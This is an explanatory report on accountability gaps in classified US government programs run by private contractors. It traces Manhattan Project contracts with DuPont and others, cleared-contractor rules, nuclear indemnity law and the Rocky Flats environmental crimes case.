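# Accountability gaps when private contractors run classified government technology programs

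## How secret government work reaches private firms

Private companies do much of the United States government's secret technical work. They design stealth aircraft and spy satellites, run the plants and laboratories that make nuclear weapons, and supply AI models that run on the military's classified networks. The practice took its modern shape in the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project, the program that built the first atomic bombs, hired industrial firms to build and run its plutonium and uranium plants. More than 12,500 contractor sites now have clearance for classified work, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

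Outsiders have difficulty checking such work because they cannot see it and because the people who do it work for a company rather than the government. There are good reasons for both, but each weakens the usual ways of holding power to account.

### Accountability in an ordinary program

Mark Bovens, a Dutch public administration scholar, describes accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. A forum that never learns the facts cannot ask about them. A forum that learns everything but cannot cut a budget, cancel a contract or punish anyone can judge the actor but not impose consequences.

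In an ordinary program, such as a civilian weather satellite, accountability runs along a chain. Voters elect Congress, which writes the law and funds an agency. Within the agency, a contracting officer, the official with legal authority to sign and administer contracts, hires a firm. Information about the work then passes back up the chain. The firm sends its invoices and test results to the contracting officer, the agency defends its budget in public hearings, and voters read about the overruns. Auditors, judges, reporters, losing bidders, and employees who speak out also act as checks. The firm answers mainly to the contracting officer, under the terms of the contract, so anything the contract omits tends to go unreported.

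An accountability gap exists when a duty that would apply to a government office, or to a firm on an unclassified contract, does not apply to a program that is both classified and contracted out.

### How a firm becomes a cleared contractor

*Acronyms and Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations defines a classified contract as any contract, license, agreement or grant whose performance requires the contractor and its employees to have access to classified information. The contract document itself may be unclassified. Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret if it could cause "serious damage", and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

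A cleared contractor is a firm that the government has approved to hold and work on classified information. A firm cannot apply for this status itself. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires sponsorship by a government contracting office or an already cleared firm, which must have a real need for the firm to see classified information. One of five security agencies then examines the firm. It must exist under American law, operate on American territory, have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings, and be free of foreign ownership or control serious enough to conflict with the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official who runs its program against insider threats must each hold a personal clearance. The firm needs separate approval to store classified material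 on site.

Two features of the system affect accountability. First, only designated government officials may make the initial decision that information is secret, but contractors then use a classification guide to apply that decision to the documents they produce, so a firm puts secrecy markings on much of its own paperwork. Second, under *Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the security agency may let a company formally exclude some owners, directors or officers from classified information, provided the board records that they will not have access and cannot harm the performance of classified contracts. This protects the secret, but it also means that people who would normally supervise a company's management may know little about part of its business.

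An agency can revoke the clearance of a firm that is unable or unwilling to protect classified information, and the firm must then return or dispose of all the classified material it holds. A milder penalty, invalidation, bars the firm from new classified contracts, but the Code of Federal Regulations lets it continue existing ones if the government customer agrees, which a customer with no other supplier has a strong reason to do.

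### What a special access program adds

Special access programs are classified programs with stricter access rules than their classification level normally requires. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves this protection for cases where a statute requires it, or where the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary security is not enough. The policy limits access to the smallest number of people necessary.

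The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) requires someone already inside a program to nominate each candidate and make the case that the person needs to know and will contribute. The candidate must hold a Secret or Top Secret clearance, be subject to random polygraph examination and sign a non-disclosure agreement specific to the program. The policy counts a contribution to oversight as a valid reason for access, but overseers still need admission from the defense officials who control the program.

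The programs also differ in how much the department admits. It will confirm that an acknowledged program exists but keeps the details classified. An unacknowledged program's existence is secret. A waived program is an unacknowledged program with tighter limits, including on which lawmakers learn of it.

Security inspection is changing too. Under the 2024 instruction, the parts of the department that own special access programs have until July 2029 to stop using the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon's main inspector of cleared firms. Each must designate another office to do the inspections, with standards at least equal to the ordinary ones. Fewer outsiders will then see the program, which is the aim of special access, but the organization with the most at stake in a program will also choose who inspects its contractors.

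### Three forms of contract

Three arrangements recur in the history of secret technology. One concerns who owns the plant, another how the firm is paid, and the third which body of law applies, so a single program can combine them.

In one arrangement, the government owns the plant or laboratory and a company runs it. The company, known as an operating contractor (the Energy Department's term is management and operating contractor), supplies the managers and workforce, while the government pays the bills and owns what they produce. Nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way. These contractors have often asked for indemnity, the government's promise to pay losses or legal claims that would otherwise fall on them, arguing that no sensible company would risk its survival on a hazardous process it does not own.

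The second is the cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which repays the firm's allowable costs and adds a set fee that does not grow with them. Suppose the parties expect a job to cost $100 million and agree on a fee of $7 million. If the job ends up costing $130 million, the government pays $137 million, and the fee falls to about 5.4% of costs. Under a contract that paid 7% of whatever the firm spent, the fee would have risen to $9.1 million, rewarding the firm for overspending. Federal law forbids such contracts. A fixed fee removes that reward, but the firm still loses little by overspending, so taxpayers depend on somebody checking the costs. Governments accept this because nobody can quote a reliable price for a machine that has never been built.

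The other transaction agreement is the newest of the three in defense work. Congress first gave the authority to NASA in 1958 and later extended it to the Defense Department, which uses it mainly for prototypes. These agreements are exempt from most federal procurement rules, including some audit rules. The exemption is meant to attract firms that have not recently done defense work under full federal cost accounting rules and would refuse to rebuild their bookkeeping for one customer. The definition of a classified contract includes such agreements, so a firm working under one still needs a clearance if the work involves classified information.

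### Why governments hire firms for secret work

The simplest reason agencies give secret work to private firms is that the firms have skills the government lacks. In 1942 no government office knew how to run a chemical plant on an industrial scale, and few today could train a leading AI model. Companies can also move faster because they already have the teams, suppliers and buildings, and they can pay more than federal salary schedules allow. It is also easier to let a contract end than to close a government department once it is staffed.

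The Congressional Research Service's *The Intelligence Community and Its Use of Contractors* (2015) gives a rare public breakdown of why intelligence agencies use contractors. After the Cold War, staff cuts and hiring limits pushed the agencies to outsource, and after September 11, 2001 they turned to firms to meet new demands quickly. By fiscal 2007 contractors made up 27% of the intelligence workforce. The agencies said they used 56% of the contract staff doing mission-related work for their unique expertise. Another 11% were doing jobs that civil servants would have done if there had been money to hire them, and about 10% were there because they cost less. Surges in work accounted for 5% and one-off projects for 3%.

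By their own count, then, the agencies hired few contractors for the flexibility that officials liked to stress. That count may be unreliable, because when GAO examined the later inventories of eight civilian intelligence agencies, it found them too inconsistent to establish how many such contractors there were or why the agencies used them. The 2007 figures also cover people working alongside government staff, most of them on government premises, rather than firms building secret systems at their own sites.

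Federal law limits outsourcing by reserving "inherently governmental" functions for federal employees, with a few exceptions. Much of the difficulty involves work that is close to inherently governmental, such as advice that shapes an official's decision. An agency that outsources too much of this work can lose the ability to judge what it is buying. The Congressional Research Service illustrates this danger with a Senate committee chairman's warning about agencies "hollowing" themselves out.

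### Separating secrecy from contracting

It is easy to blame secrecy for a problem that contracting caused, or the reverse. Setting the two apart helps.

| | Government staff do the work | A private firm does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Weather forecasting by a federal agency. Officials answer to their superiors and to public hearings, and anyone can request the agency's records. | A civilian satellite built by a company. The contract and its price are largely public and rivals can complain, but most of the firm's internal files are private. |
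| **Secret** | Codebreaking by intelligence agency employees. The public sees little, but the agency holds its own files and commands its own staff, and cleared overseers can question both. | The wartime plutonium plant. The public sees little, and much of the knowledge, the paperwork and the staff belongs to a company. |

The question is whether a program in the bottom right-hand cell, which is both secret and contracted out, loses more accountability than it would from secrecy or contracting alone, and whether the combined loss exceeds the sum of the two separate losses.

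There is a good argument that combining secrecy with contracting weakens accountability more than either does alone. Contracting works tolerably in the open because visible prices, competitors and reporters make up for the government's weaker control over a company's staff. Secrecy works tolerably inside government because officials can still know what is being done and command the people doing it, even though they cannot tell the public. When a private firm runs a secret program, outsiders can no longer check the contractor, and officials have less knowledge of the work and less control over the people doing it.

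Secrecy and contracting can also cause overlapping losses of accountability. If the public could not have read a classified document anyway, it hardly matters to them whether an agency or a company holds it. Cleared firms also have duties that ordinary firms do not, including allowing government inspection of their premises. The net effect on accountability may well differ between public records, audits, Congress and the courts.

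### What the security inspectors check

When a company's work is secret, the government inspects the company. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does most of these inspections, covering an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts. GAO examined the agency's performance in an April 2026 review (GAO-26-107861). The case for inspection is strong because foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year.

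In fiscal 2025 the agency completed 4,634 security reviews. It recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in the year. Contractors had reported most of these themselves, and most involved classified information turning up on unclassified systems. By September 2025 the agency had closed about 70% of the violations. It was also tracking 1,032 open vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a firm's security program that someone could exploit.

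Those counts are probably low, because the agency does not review every facility. Pentagon guidance sets a baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months. In fiscal 2023 the agency was responsible for reviewing 9,611 contractor facilities, and at its 2025 pace, reviewing them all once would take about two years. Its officials told GAO that for every year a review is delayed, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities.

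The main constraints are money and staff. The agency warned in 2023 that it could oversee only 25 to 30% of the cleared industrial base. Its preferred solution was to add 436 field staff, which would have more than doubled its industrial security workforce at the time. By September 2025 the Pentagon office above it had adopted none of its proposals, saying they had too little data and were too weakly linked to policy requirements. The agency grew to 479 industrial security staff in 2025, though many of the new posts went to headquarters. A center set up to relieve the field offices oversees about 5,000 lower-risk sites. In June 2025 it had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors, and a pilot project would give contractors more of the tasks in security reviews. GAO made four recommendations, including a plan for dealing with the staff shortage and a full assessment of the center, and the Defense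 Department agreed to all four.

More inspectors would better protect secrets but would do little for wider accountability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the purpose of a security review is to verify that the contractor is protecting classified information and following the security rules. A firm could pass every review while its program broke the law, endangered its workers or wasted billions. Catching those problems is the job of contracting officers, auditors, lawmakers and judges, who need access to the classified information before they can begin. Military officials told GAO that they have trouble checking even security compliance in the agency's database for firms working on their own classified contracts.

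## The Manhattan Project contracts: DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman

The Manhattan Project's contracts shaped later contracts at nuclear weapons plants for decades. To build a bomb, the Army needed plutonium or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. In 1942 nobody knew which would be easier to produce, so the Army paid companies to pursue both. At Hanford, in Washington State, the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran reactors that made plutonium. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Union Carbide ran the K-25 plant and Tennessee Eastman ran the Y-12 plant. Both plants separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Brigadier General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers directed the project from September 1942.

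### Why DuPont did not want the job

DuPont supplied 40% of the Allies' gunpowder in the First World War, and critics later called it a "merchant of death" that had encouraged the war for profit. Its president, Walter Carpenter, thought the charge baseless but expected to hear it again, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He also feared an accident and called the conceivable losses "just appalling—cataclysmic".

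The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, which the government, the University of Chicago and DuPont agreed on shortly before the final contract, describes how the Army brought DuPont in by stages. In August and September 1942 DuPont lent engineers to the university, where physicists were designing the first reactor. The company knew only that the work had great military importance. In October it agreed to help design a plant for recovering plutonium without knowing what the plant was for. It learned the purpose in November, sent staff to Chicago for three days, and reported grave difficulties but no obvious fatal obstacle.

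DuPont then suggested that the government compare plutonium with the rival methods before committing itself. The government set up a committee of five, three of them borrowed from DuPont, which spent six days on the review. After the committee reported, the government asked DuPont again, and the company accepted on December 21, 1942.

Most of the people who reviewed the plutonium project worked for DuPont, the firm that would build it. DuPont was looking for reasons to stay out, whereas the usual worry is that reviewers will favor a contract for their employer. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes Groves's choice of DuPont staff for the committee as a way to entice the company further in.

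### The dollar, the costs and the patents

The government repaid all of DuPont's costs and added a fee of one dollar. Aerospace Corporation's *Authority Review* (1985), written for the Energy Department, reproduces parts of the final contract, signed in November 1943. The parties estimated that the plant would cost about $329 million to design, build and equip, and about $45 million to run for its first year. DuPont could pay its staff at its own rates, which were 150 to 250% of what the government or universities paid for equivalent work, and charge a share of its general overheads. Groves persuaded the comptroller general, the head of GAO, to accept these terms.

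Carpenter had wanted no fee, and Groves wrote in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* that the one-dollar fee was included "for purely legal reasons". According to Groves, the government paid the dollar in full soon after Japan surrendered, but auditors disallowed part of it because the contract's expected term had not run out, and they asked for 33 cents back. That left DuPont with 67 cents, although some retellings differ by a cent. TIME reported in 1950 that the government had only just paid, because terminating the contract had taken so long. Groves is the better authority on the amount, since he ran the project and explains the auditors' reasoning. The payment date is less certain, because he was writing many years later and TIME was reporting a recent event.

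Like any contractor on a fixed fee, DuPont had little reason to economize. The 1943 memorandum ranks cost behind speed, assurance of production and safety, as "secondary, though never to be left out of consideration". DuPont gave its figures as rough estimates because it had not finished designing the plant.

Groves recalled that Carpenter wanted to ensure that DuPont received no patent rights from the work. *MDH B1V13 General Patents*, a volume of the Army's internal history of the project, treats DuPont as an exception to the standard patent clauses. The contract gave the government a permanent, royalty-free license to use DuPont's own inventions and secret processes, but only at the plant and only for national defense, and the government could not pass the license to a later owner. DuPont answered the charge of profiteering by giving up any claim to atomic patents, while still protecting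 its ordinary chemical business.

### Who carried the risk

The memorandum frankly describes what could go wrong. If the cooling water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the water around the uranium would start to boil within three seconds. The reactor might burst, the uranium might burn, and a cloud of radioactive smoke would kill or injure people until the air had diluted it. The government therefore chose a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the operating area.

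DuPont would not accept that risk for a one-dollar fee. Under the contract, the government agreed to cover any loss, expense or damage arising from the work, including injuries and deaths, even if DuPont's employees were to blame. It also agreed to defend the company in court and pay every final judgment. DuPont could lose this protection only if the government established that a corporate officer had directly caused the harm through bad faith or willful misconduct. The contract listed these officers, from the chairman down to the assistant treasurers, so a Hanford plant manager's recklessness would not have ended the protection unless he also held one of those offices.

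DuPont also wanted the president's personal approval. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, wrote to Roosevelt to explain why the United States was taking responsibility for the unusual hazards. Roosevelt initialed the letter and DuPont kept a copy. The government's legal authority came from the First War Powers Act of 1941, which let the parties disregard other laws on making and changing contracts.

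Groves gave two reasons why ordinary insurance was impossible. First, a large policy has to be spread among many insurers, and all of them would have needed to know about the secret plant. Second, nobody could estimate how likely an accident was, how far the damage would spread or how many years might pass before people fell ill. He thought that no group of insurers could have written the policy even after complete disclosure. An open project to build the same reactors would probably have needed government indemnity too, but because this one was secret, the public, which would pay any claims, did not know that the government had accepted the liability.

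The indemnity had advantages for anyone the plant injured. The government could not go bankrupt, and it set up a special fund, under DuPont's control, to pay claims for many years. Groves was thinking of the women who painted watch dials with radium during the First World War, whose illnesses took years to appear. But government officials had to approve each claim, and claimants first had to know the plant might have harmed them. Congress later made indemnity for nuclear contractors part of general law.

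The indemnity also weakened the financial pressure on the firm to be careful. DuPont promised to work as safely as its judgment allowed but refused responsibility for the results. The University of Chicago, which supplied the science and had to agree to major technical decisions, gave no guarantee either. But DuPont had a strong safety record and a reputation to protect, and according to the museum's account, it built Hanford without a major accident.

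### What the workers knew

Hanford's operators and construction workers did not know the purpose of their work. Engineers and supervisors knew what they had to do but not why. A signed memorandum admitted that extreme secrecy was slowing the work and lowering its quality, and would continue to do so.

Workers at small firms that shaped uranium for the reactors knew even less. DuPont's records list 14 commercial firms that handled the metal during the war, many of them ordinary machine shops. Aerospace Corporation found that DuPont and the university placed orders before they could disclose the hazards, and that in some cases nobody ever discussed the hazards with the shop. One purchase order listed the uranium as "special metal". In April 1943 an official described a job in which a firm was about to machine classified material without being given any classified information.

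Doctors and scientists from the Chicago laboratory visited the shops, sampled the air, recommended precautions and reviewed workers' physical examinations. DuPont paid for medical care, spending $465 at one steel company and $76 at a toolmaker. The medical records went to DuPont, and shop owners depended on their customers both for the work and for information about whether it was safe.

The university's subcontracts bound each shop to the terms of the university's main contract, while acknowledging that the shop had not seen them. Those terms could not increase what the shop owed in money or materials. Because the main contract carried the government's indemnity, the clause binding shops to it protected their owners, but a worker could not have relied on an arrangement nobody had told him about.

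Aerospace Corporation prepared its review to establish whether the Energy Department had authority to clean up the old sites, and evidence of government control and contractor ignorance supported that authority. Even so, the review drew on wartime letters and DuPont's own history. In 1981 surveyors found raised radioactivity in two buildings at a former shop in Toledo, Ohio, but saw no immediate hazard. Aerospace thought it unlikely that the current owners of most such sites knew about the wartime work.

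### Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman

Carbide and Eastman had narrower jobs than DuPont. The K-25 plant pumped uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter atoms passed through slightly more easily. Kellex, which the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg created for the project, designed the plant, J. A. Jones Construction built the main building, and Union Carbide's subsidiary Carbide and Carbon Chemicals operated it. The Y-12 plant used magnets to separate beams of uranium atoms by weight. Stone & Webster built it, and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak, operated it, recruiting and training a workforce that grew to about 22,000.

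Both operators had cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts that paid more than a nominal fee. Tennessee Eastman received $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven "racetracks", the large oval banks of magnets that separated the uranium isotopes, and $4,000 for each additional one. The monthly fee was $75,000 with seven racetracks and $83,000 with nine.

Eastman's fee rose with the size of the plant, so the company had a modest interest in a larger Y-12, although the Army decided how many racetracks to build. DuPont had no such interest at Hanford, but it had more control over the work because it designed and built the plant it would operate. An operator at Oak Ridge who inherited a badly designed plant had every reason to complain to the Army. DuPont would have been complaining about its own engineers, so the Army relied more heavily on the university to question the company's choices.

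The physical risks differed too. The Oak Ridge plants had corrosive chemicals, high voltages and a danger of accidental chain reactions where enriched uranium collected, but they did not have a reactor that could spread radioactive smoke across a region. This difference helps explain why DuPont bargained so hard over liability. Its one-dollar fee was a response to the company's history, not the standard fee for secret work.

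### Who could check the companies

The companies answered mainly to Groves and his officers. An Army contracting officer had to approve DuPont's orders of $2,000 or more for uranium work, and the government had to approve major technical decisions. Army auditors checked costs as the work went on. Groves reported to the Military Policy Committee, a small panel led by Bush that included Army and Navy members. These people had the clearance and expertise to ask hard questions, but they all wanted the bomb as quickly as possible.

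The contract normally let DuPont give other government investigators documents and information about the work, once the contracting officer had had a chance to warn the head of the investigating agency that secrets were involved. But the secretary of war could suspend that permission for any investigation if he decided that disclosure would harm the war effort or national defense. He or the acting secretary had to sign the order personally, which would at least have shown who had blocked an inquiry. Still, the head of the department running the program could decide whether DuPont talked to anyone investigating it.

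### How the money was hidden from Congress

Until 1944 the project drew on funds that Congress had already given the War Department, mainly from the Corps of Engineers and an account called "Expediting Production", so it did not need new money from Congress by name. When those funds ran short, Groves and his superiors hid requests for more inside other items in the Army budget. The project eventually received about $2.3 billion and had spent $2.19 billion by the end of 1946.

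Some members of Congress had to be told about the project, because an appropriations committee might otherwise have struck out its unexplained items. In February 1944, 14 months after DuPont accepted the job, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall and Bush briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. In June they similarly briefed four senators: Majority Leader Alben Barkley, Minority Leader Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, identifies these seven as the members who knew the secret.

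Stimson briefed the House leaders on spending and future needs, Marshall on the place of the bomb in war strategy, and Bush on the science. The leaders approved without reservation. Rayburn would learn in advance where the money was hidden and tell the other two, and together they would ask a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Catie Edmondson, a reporter interviewed for Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, describes the passage of $800 million this way as "entirely a leadership-driven exploit".

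Pry uses this history to dispute the common claim that Congress played no role. He is right that the project depended on congressional leaders. But by the time they learned of it, the contracts were signed and both sites were under construction, and they agreed to keep their colleagues from asking questions. Their approval gave the project some democratic authority but little scrutiny.

Harry Truman was the senator most likely to provide that scrutiny because he chaired a committee that investigated waste and profiteering in war production. In June 1943 his staff asked about a plant at Pasco, near Hanford, and Stimson telephoned to ask him to leave it alone. Truman agreed. At one point the committee also decided to visit the site, but the War Department refused. Truman was not among the seven whom Stimson briefed in 1944, and he did not learn the plant's purpose until he became president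 in April 1945.

Other members of Congress grew restless. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, whose office supervised the Expediting Production money, wrote to Stimson in February 1945 that the project employed 120,000 people and that lawmakers were hearing rumors of great waste from their constituents (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). He had recently told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had spent $1.2 billion, was working at the president's direction and was vital to winning the war. He had refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

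Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. On February 24, 1945, a year after Patterson had talked him out of visiting the project, Engel told Patterson and Groves that he had a duty to find out what the money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but he assured Engel that Bush and other eminent people supported it, that Groves worked on it full time, and that the country's most capable industrial companies held the contracts.

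Patterson used the contractors' reputation as a reason not to examine their work. Engel had some leverage, however, because the House was due to debate a report on the War Department's funding that Wednesday. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing, roads and industrial facilities, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives to visit the main sites. In May five House appropriators, including Engel, toured Oak Ridge, gaining more access through the threat of an open dispute over money than through any formal right to information.

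### Was it a good bargain?

The case for these arrangements is strong. DuPont took the job in December 1942, its first Hanford reactor was running by September 1944, and plutonium from Hanford powered the test explosion in July 1945. Uranium from Oak Ridge fueled the Hiroshima bomb. DuPont gave up its profit, and auditors watched the accounts closely enough to recover a third of a dollar. Germany might have learned from a public budget debate that the United States was serious about the bomb, at a time when American officials feared Germany was ahead.

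Secrecy kept Germany and Japan from finding out about the project, but Soviet spies learned of it while most of Congress was still unaware. Excluding lawmakers was therefore not enough to protect the secret, and the loss of accountability brought less security than Groves believed at the time. This does not show that Congress could have kept the secret.

The strongest criticism of the bargain concerns risk rather than money. Groves, DuPont and the Chicago scientists understood that an accident could be catastrophic, and they planned remote sites, thick shields and medical checks. But nobody involved in these decisions represented the workers or the people living nearby, who could not bargain over a danger they did not know about. The Army took land for Hanford without telling even Washington State's members of Congress what it was for. Wartime urgency can justify much of this, but it justifies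 hiding a plant's purpose better than hiding the hazards of the metal its machinists handled.

The arrangement also depended on trust that may be hard to repeat. Pry attributes the leaders' cooperation largely to their respect for Stimson and the unity that followed Pearl Harbor, and he suggests that a more partisan Congress might not be able to sustain a similar project. Standing rules now require the executive branch to report secret programs to Congress, but none existed in 1945, so access depended on whom Stimson chose to tell.

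DuPont had insisted on the right to leave nine months after the war, and General Electric took over Hanford in 1946. The danger outlasted DuPont's contract. The signatories of the 1943 memorandum had expected the plant to need indefinite storage for 25 million gallons of radioactive liquid waste for each year it ran at full capacity.

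## What happened at the nuclear weapons plants after the war

On January 1, 1947, the Army handed the bomb plants to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, but companies went on running them. General Electric ran Hanford, Union Carbide stayed at Oak Ridge, and DuPont later returned to run a new plutonium plant on the Savannah River. James Ramey, in *Economy in Government Contracting*, counted more than 135,000 people working directly in the program in the early 1960s, of whom about 7,000 were commission employees.

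Ramey, one of the agency's commissioners, defended the system well. The commission decided "what" to do and the operating contractor decided "how", much as a board of directors leaves daily business to a manager. Commission staff worked beside the contractors and approved their larger subcontracts and salaries. Ramey argued that a fixed fee at least gave the firm no reason to cut corners on safety. He was wary of incentive fees because a firm might meet a cost target by skimping on maintenance.

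His argument covered the firm's motives but not the agency's. The company that ran a plant produced nearly all the information about it. The commission that received this information needed the plant's output and also judged whether the plant was safe. Inspectors from other agencies had little legal power over the plants and often could not get in. The government had also promised to pay if the neighbors sued, so a leak did not threaten the company's own money.

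### The Price-Anderson indemnity

The government's promise to cover its contractors' losses had grown since the Army made that commitment to DuPont at Hanford. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided up to $500 million to indemnify weapons contractors as well as commercial nuclear power plants, according to a later U.S. Senate report. The act covers anyone who might be legally liable for a nuclear accident arising from the government's contracts. Senators discussed a hypothetical crash of a badly maintained airplane into a reactor, in which the airplane company would also have been covered.

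The indemnity applies even when a contractor causes the accident through gross negligence or willful misconduct, according to the Department of Energy's report to Congress, *Price-Anderson Act* (2023). DuPont's wartime contract, by contrast, withdrew protection if a corporate officer acted in bad faith. The indemnity is this broad so that victims can collect without first working out which of many firms was to blame. They can also bring their claims in a single federal court, have three years to sue after discovering the harm, and need not prove negligence after the worst accidents. In return, the law caps total damages and restricts punitive ones. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to take whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the public.

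In 1988, Congress raised the indemnity limit for the Energy Department, which had inherited the weapons plants, to $9.43 billion and required indemnity in every department contract with a risk of nuclear accident. It also let the department fine indemnified contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. Seven named organizations were exempt from the fines, and the department automatically forgave fines on nonprofit educational institutions. Congress ended the exemptions and automatic forgiveness in 2005, although a nonprofit's fines still cannot exceed its fees for the year. The indemnity limit had reached about $13.7 billion by 2018, and the department's authority to grant indemnity now lasts through 2065.

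Much of the public argument over the liability limit concerns power companies. Critics regard the limit as an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say it guarantees compensation that ordinary lawsuits might deliver late or never (Congressional Research Service, 2025). For weapons contractors, the more important question is what reason they still have to be careful. Before 1988 they could lose a contract, their reputation or a criminal case, but they had little to fear from lawsuits by injured neighbors.

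### Rocky Flats before the raid

The Rocky Flats plant, 16 miles northwest of downtown Denver, made plutonium triggers for nuclear warheads. Dow Chemical ran it from the 1950s until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. Much of what is known about its last years comes from a federal investigation and from a report by Special Grand Jury 89-2, *Colorado Federal District Court Report of the Federal District Special Grand Jury* (1992). Prosecutors and the judge disputed parts of the jurors' evidence, but other sources support several of the jurors' main findings.

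The dispute began with the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a federal law that took effect in November 1980 and required permits for storing or treating hazardous waste. In 1983 the Energy Department's top lawyer claimed that weapons plants were exempt. After a judge rejected that view in a case about Oak Ridge, the department argued that waste containing radioactive material was exempt, then gradually conceded. In 1987 its lawyers at Rocky Flats and Rockwell's lawyers argued more narrowly that the plant's "residues", mixed wastes from which somebody might one day recover plutonium, were not waste. The plant had about 4,500 drums of them, some more than 20 years old. In 1990 a judge rejected this argument too.

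The department had a lawful alternative, because Congress had allowed the president to exempt a plant from the waste law for national security reasons. Neither the department nor its contractors asked for an exemption, which would have required the president to take responsibility for the decision. Instead, between 1985 and 1989 the department turned away nearly every inspector from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Colorado health department, citing "national security" or lack of jurisdiction. In 1987 it applied for a permit to burn waste in a new incinerator but would not let the EPA see it.

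The department had too few staff to oversee environment and safety at the plant itself. In late 1985 it had about 55 employees there, two of whom worked part-time on environment and safety. *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that a House subcommittee later found the equivalent of two full-time environmental overseers for much of Rockwell's tenure. The jurors found that department officials relied entirely on Rockwell for the environmental information they gave the public. When Rockwell wanted to send a message to a regulator or a reporter, it usually drafted a letter, and a department employee had it retyped on government letterhead.

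By then Ramey's safeguard was also gone. Rockwell could earn millions of dollars in performance bonuses, and the jurors found that the department left environmental compliance out of the bonus criteria between 1985 and 1989. A manager who spent money on waste storage instead of weapons production therefore put the company's bonus at risk.

The Colorado health department knew of violations as early as November 1985 and did not pursue charges, so secrecy does not explain all of this. The FBI later drew most of its grounds for a search from documents in the state's files. An EPA supervisor told the jurors that his agency would never have tolerated such violations from a private business but could not take another federal agency to court. In 1988 the plant agreed to pay $47,500 for toxic waste violations, then the largest civil penalty ever imposed on a federal facility, according to the Los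 Angeles Times' *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste*.

### The raid, the plea and the grand jury

FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats on June 6, 1989. Rockwell lost the contract, and the engineering firm EG&G took over in January 1990. A grand jury of 23 Colorado citizens heard 110 witnesses over more than two years. *Showdown at Rocky Flats* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) reconstructs the grand jury's investigation in detail. One worker testified that he had warned his foreman about leaking blocks of solidified waste and that the foreman told him to cap them with concrete to fool inspectors. An Energy Department inspector testified that after he reported the leaks, the plant's manager had a fence built to keep him away. Jurors also heard that after a chromic acid spill in February 1989, the plant sprayed contaminated water over frozen fields, and the water ran into creeks.

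The jurors decided to indict five Rockwell managers, three department managers, Rockwell and EG&G. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating with Rockwell for months. In March 1992 the company pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanors and agreed to pay a fine of $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, and the settlement protected Rockwell and its workers from further prosecution. The jurors refused to endorse it and wrote their own report, which accused the department and its contractors of an ongoing criminal enterprise. The judge sealed the report, but someone leaked it to a Denver weekly, and the judge released an edited version in January 1993.

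The case was hard to prosecute because environmental law was new, its application to bomb plants was unsettled, and there was no legal way to treat or dispose of some of the mixed waste. Congress had exempted the department from oversight by the workplace safety regulator, so prosecutors could not use evidence of hazards to workers. They chose not to charge Rockwell over an older incinerator because the department had "endorsed and directed" its use. The judge said the jurors' report did not meet the required standard of evidence, although the Justice Department had refused to help them write it.

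Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor, told the House subcommittee that he had expected to find rogue individuals and instead found an institution whose habits nobody had challenged. "How do you indict a culture?" he asked. The chairman, Howard Wolpe, replied that a culture is made up of individuals and that the purpose of law is to change what they do. His subcommittee calculated that Rockwell's fine was $4 million less than the company had earned from the plant during its crimes, from 1987 to 1989. The Justice Department called the report misleading and said its prosecutors had made sound judgments on the evidence.

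Prosecutors had reason to doubt that a jury would convict a manager for doing what the government had told him to do. But the plea meant there was no trial, so neither the managers nor the officials who supervised them had to explain themselves in public. Rockwell paid its own fine, which prosecutors described as a first for a department contractor. It later tried to cancel the plea agreement, but an appeals court refused.

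### Who paid the neighbors

A landowners' suit was settled in 1985 for $10 million, of which the federal government paid about $8.75 million. In 1990 other neighbors sued Dow and Rockwell over plutonium on their land. A jury awarded them $554 million in 2006, and with interest the judgment reached $926 million in 2008, including $200 million in punitive damages. The Energy Department was to pay for both companies under their indemnity agreements, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Big Suits* (2008). An appeals court threw out that judgment in 2010, but a second appeal revived part of the neighbors' case in 2015.

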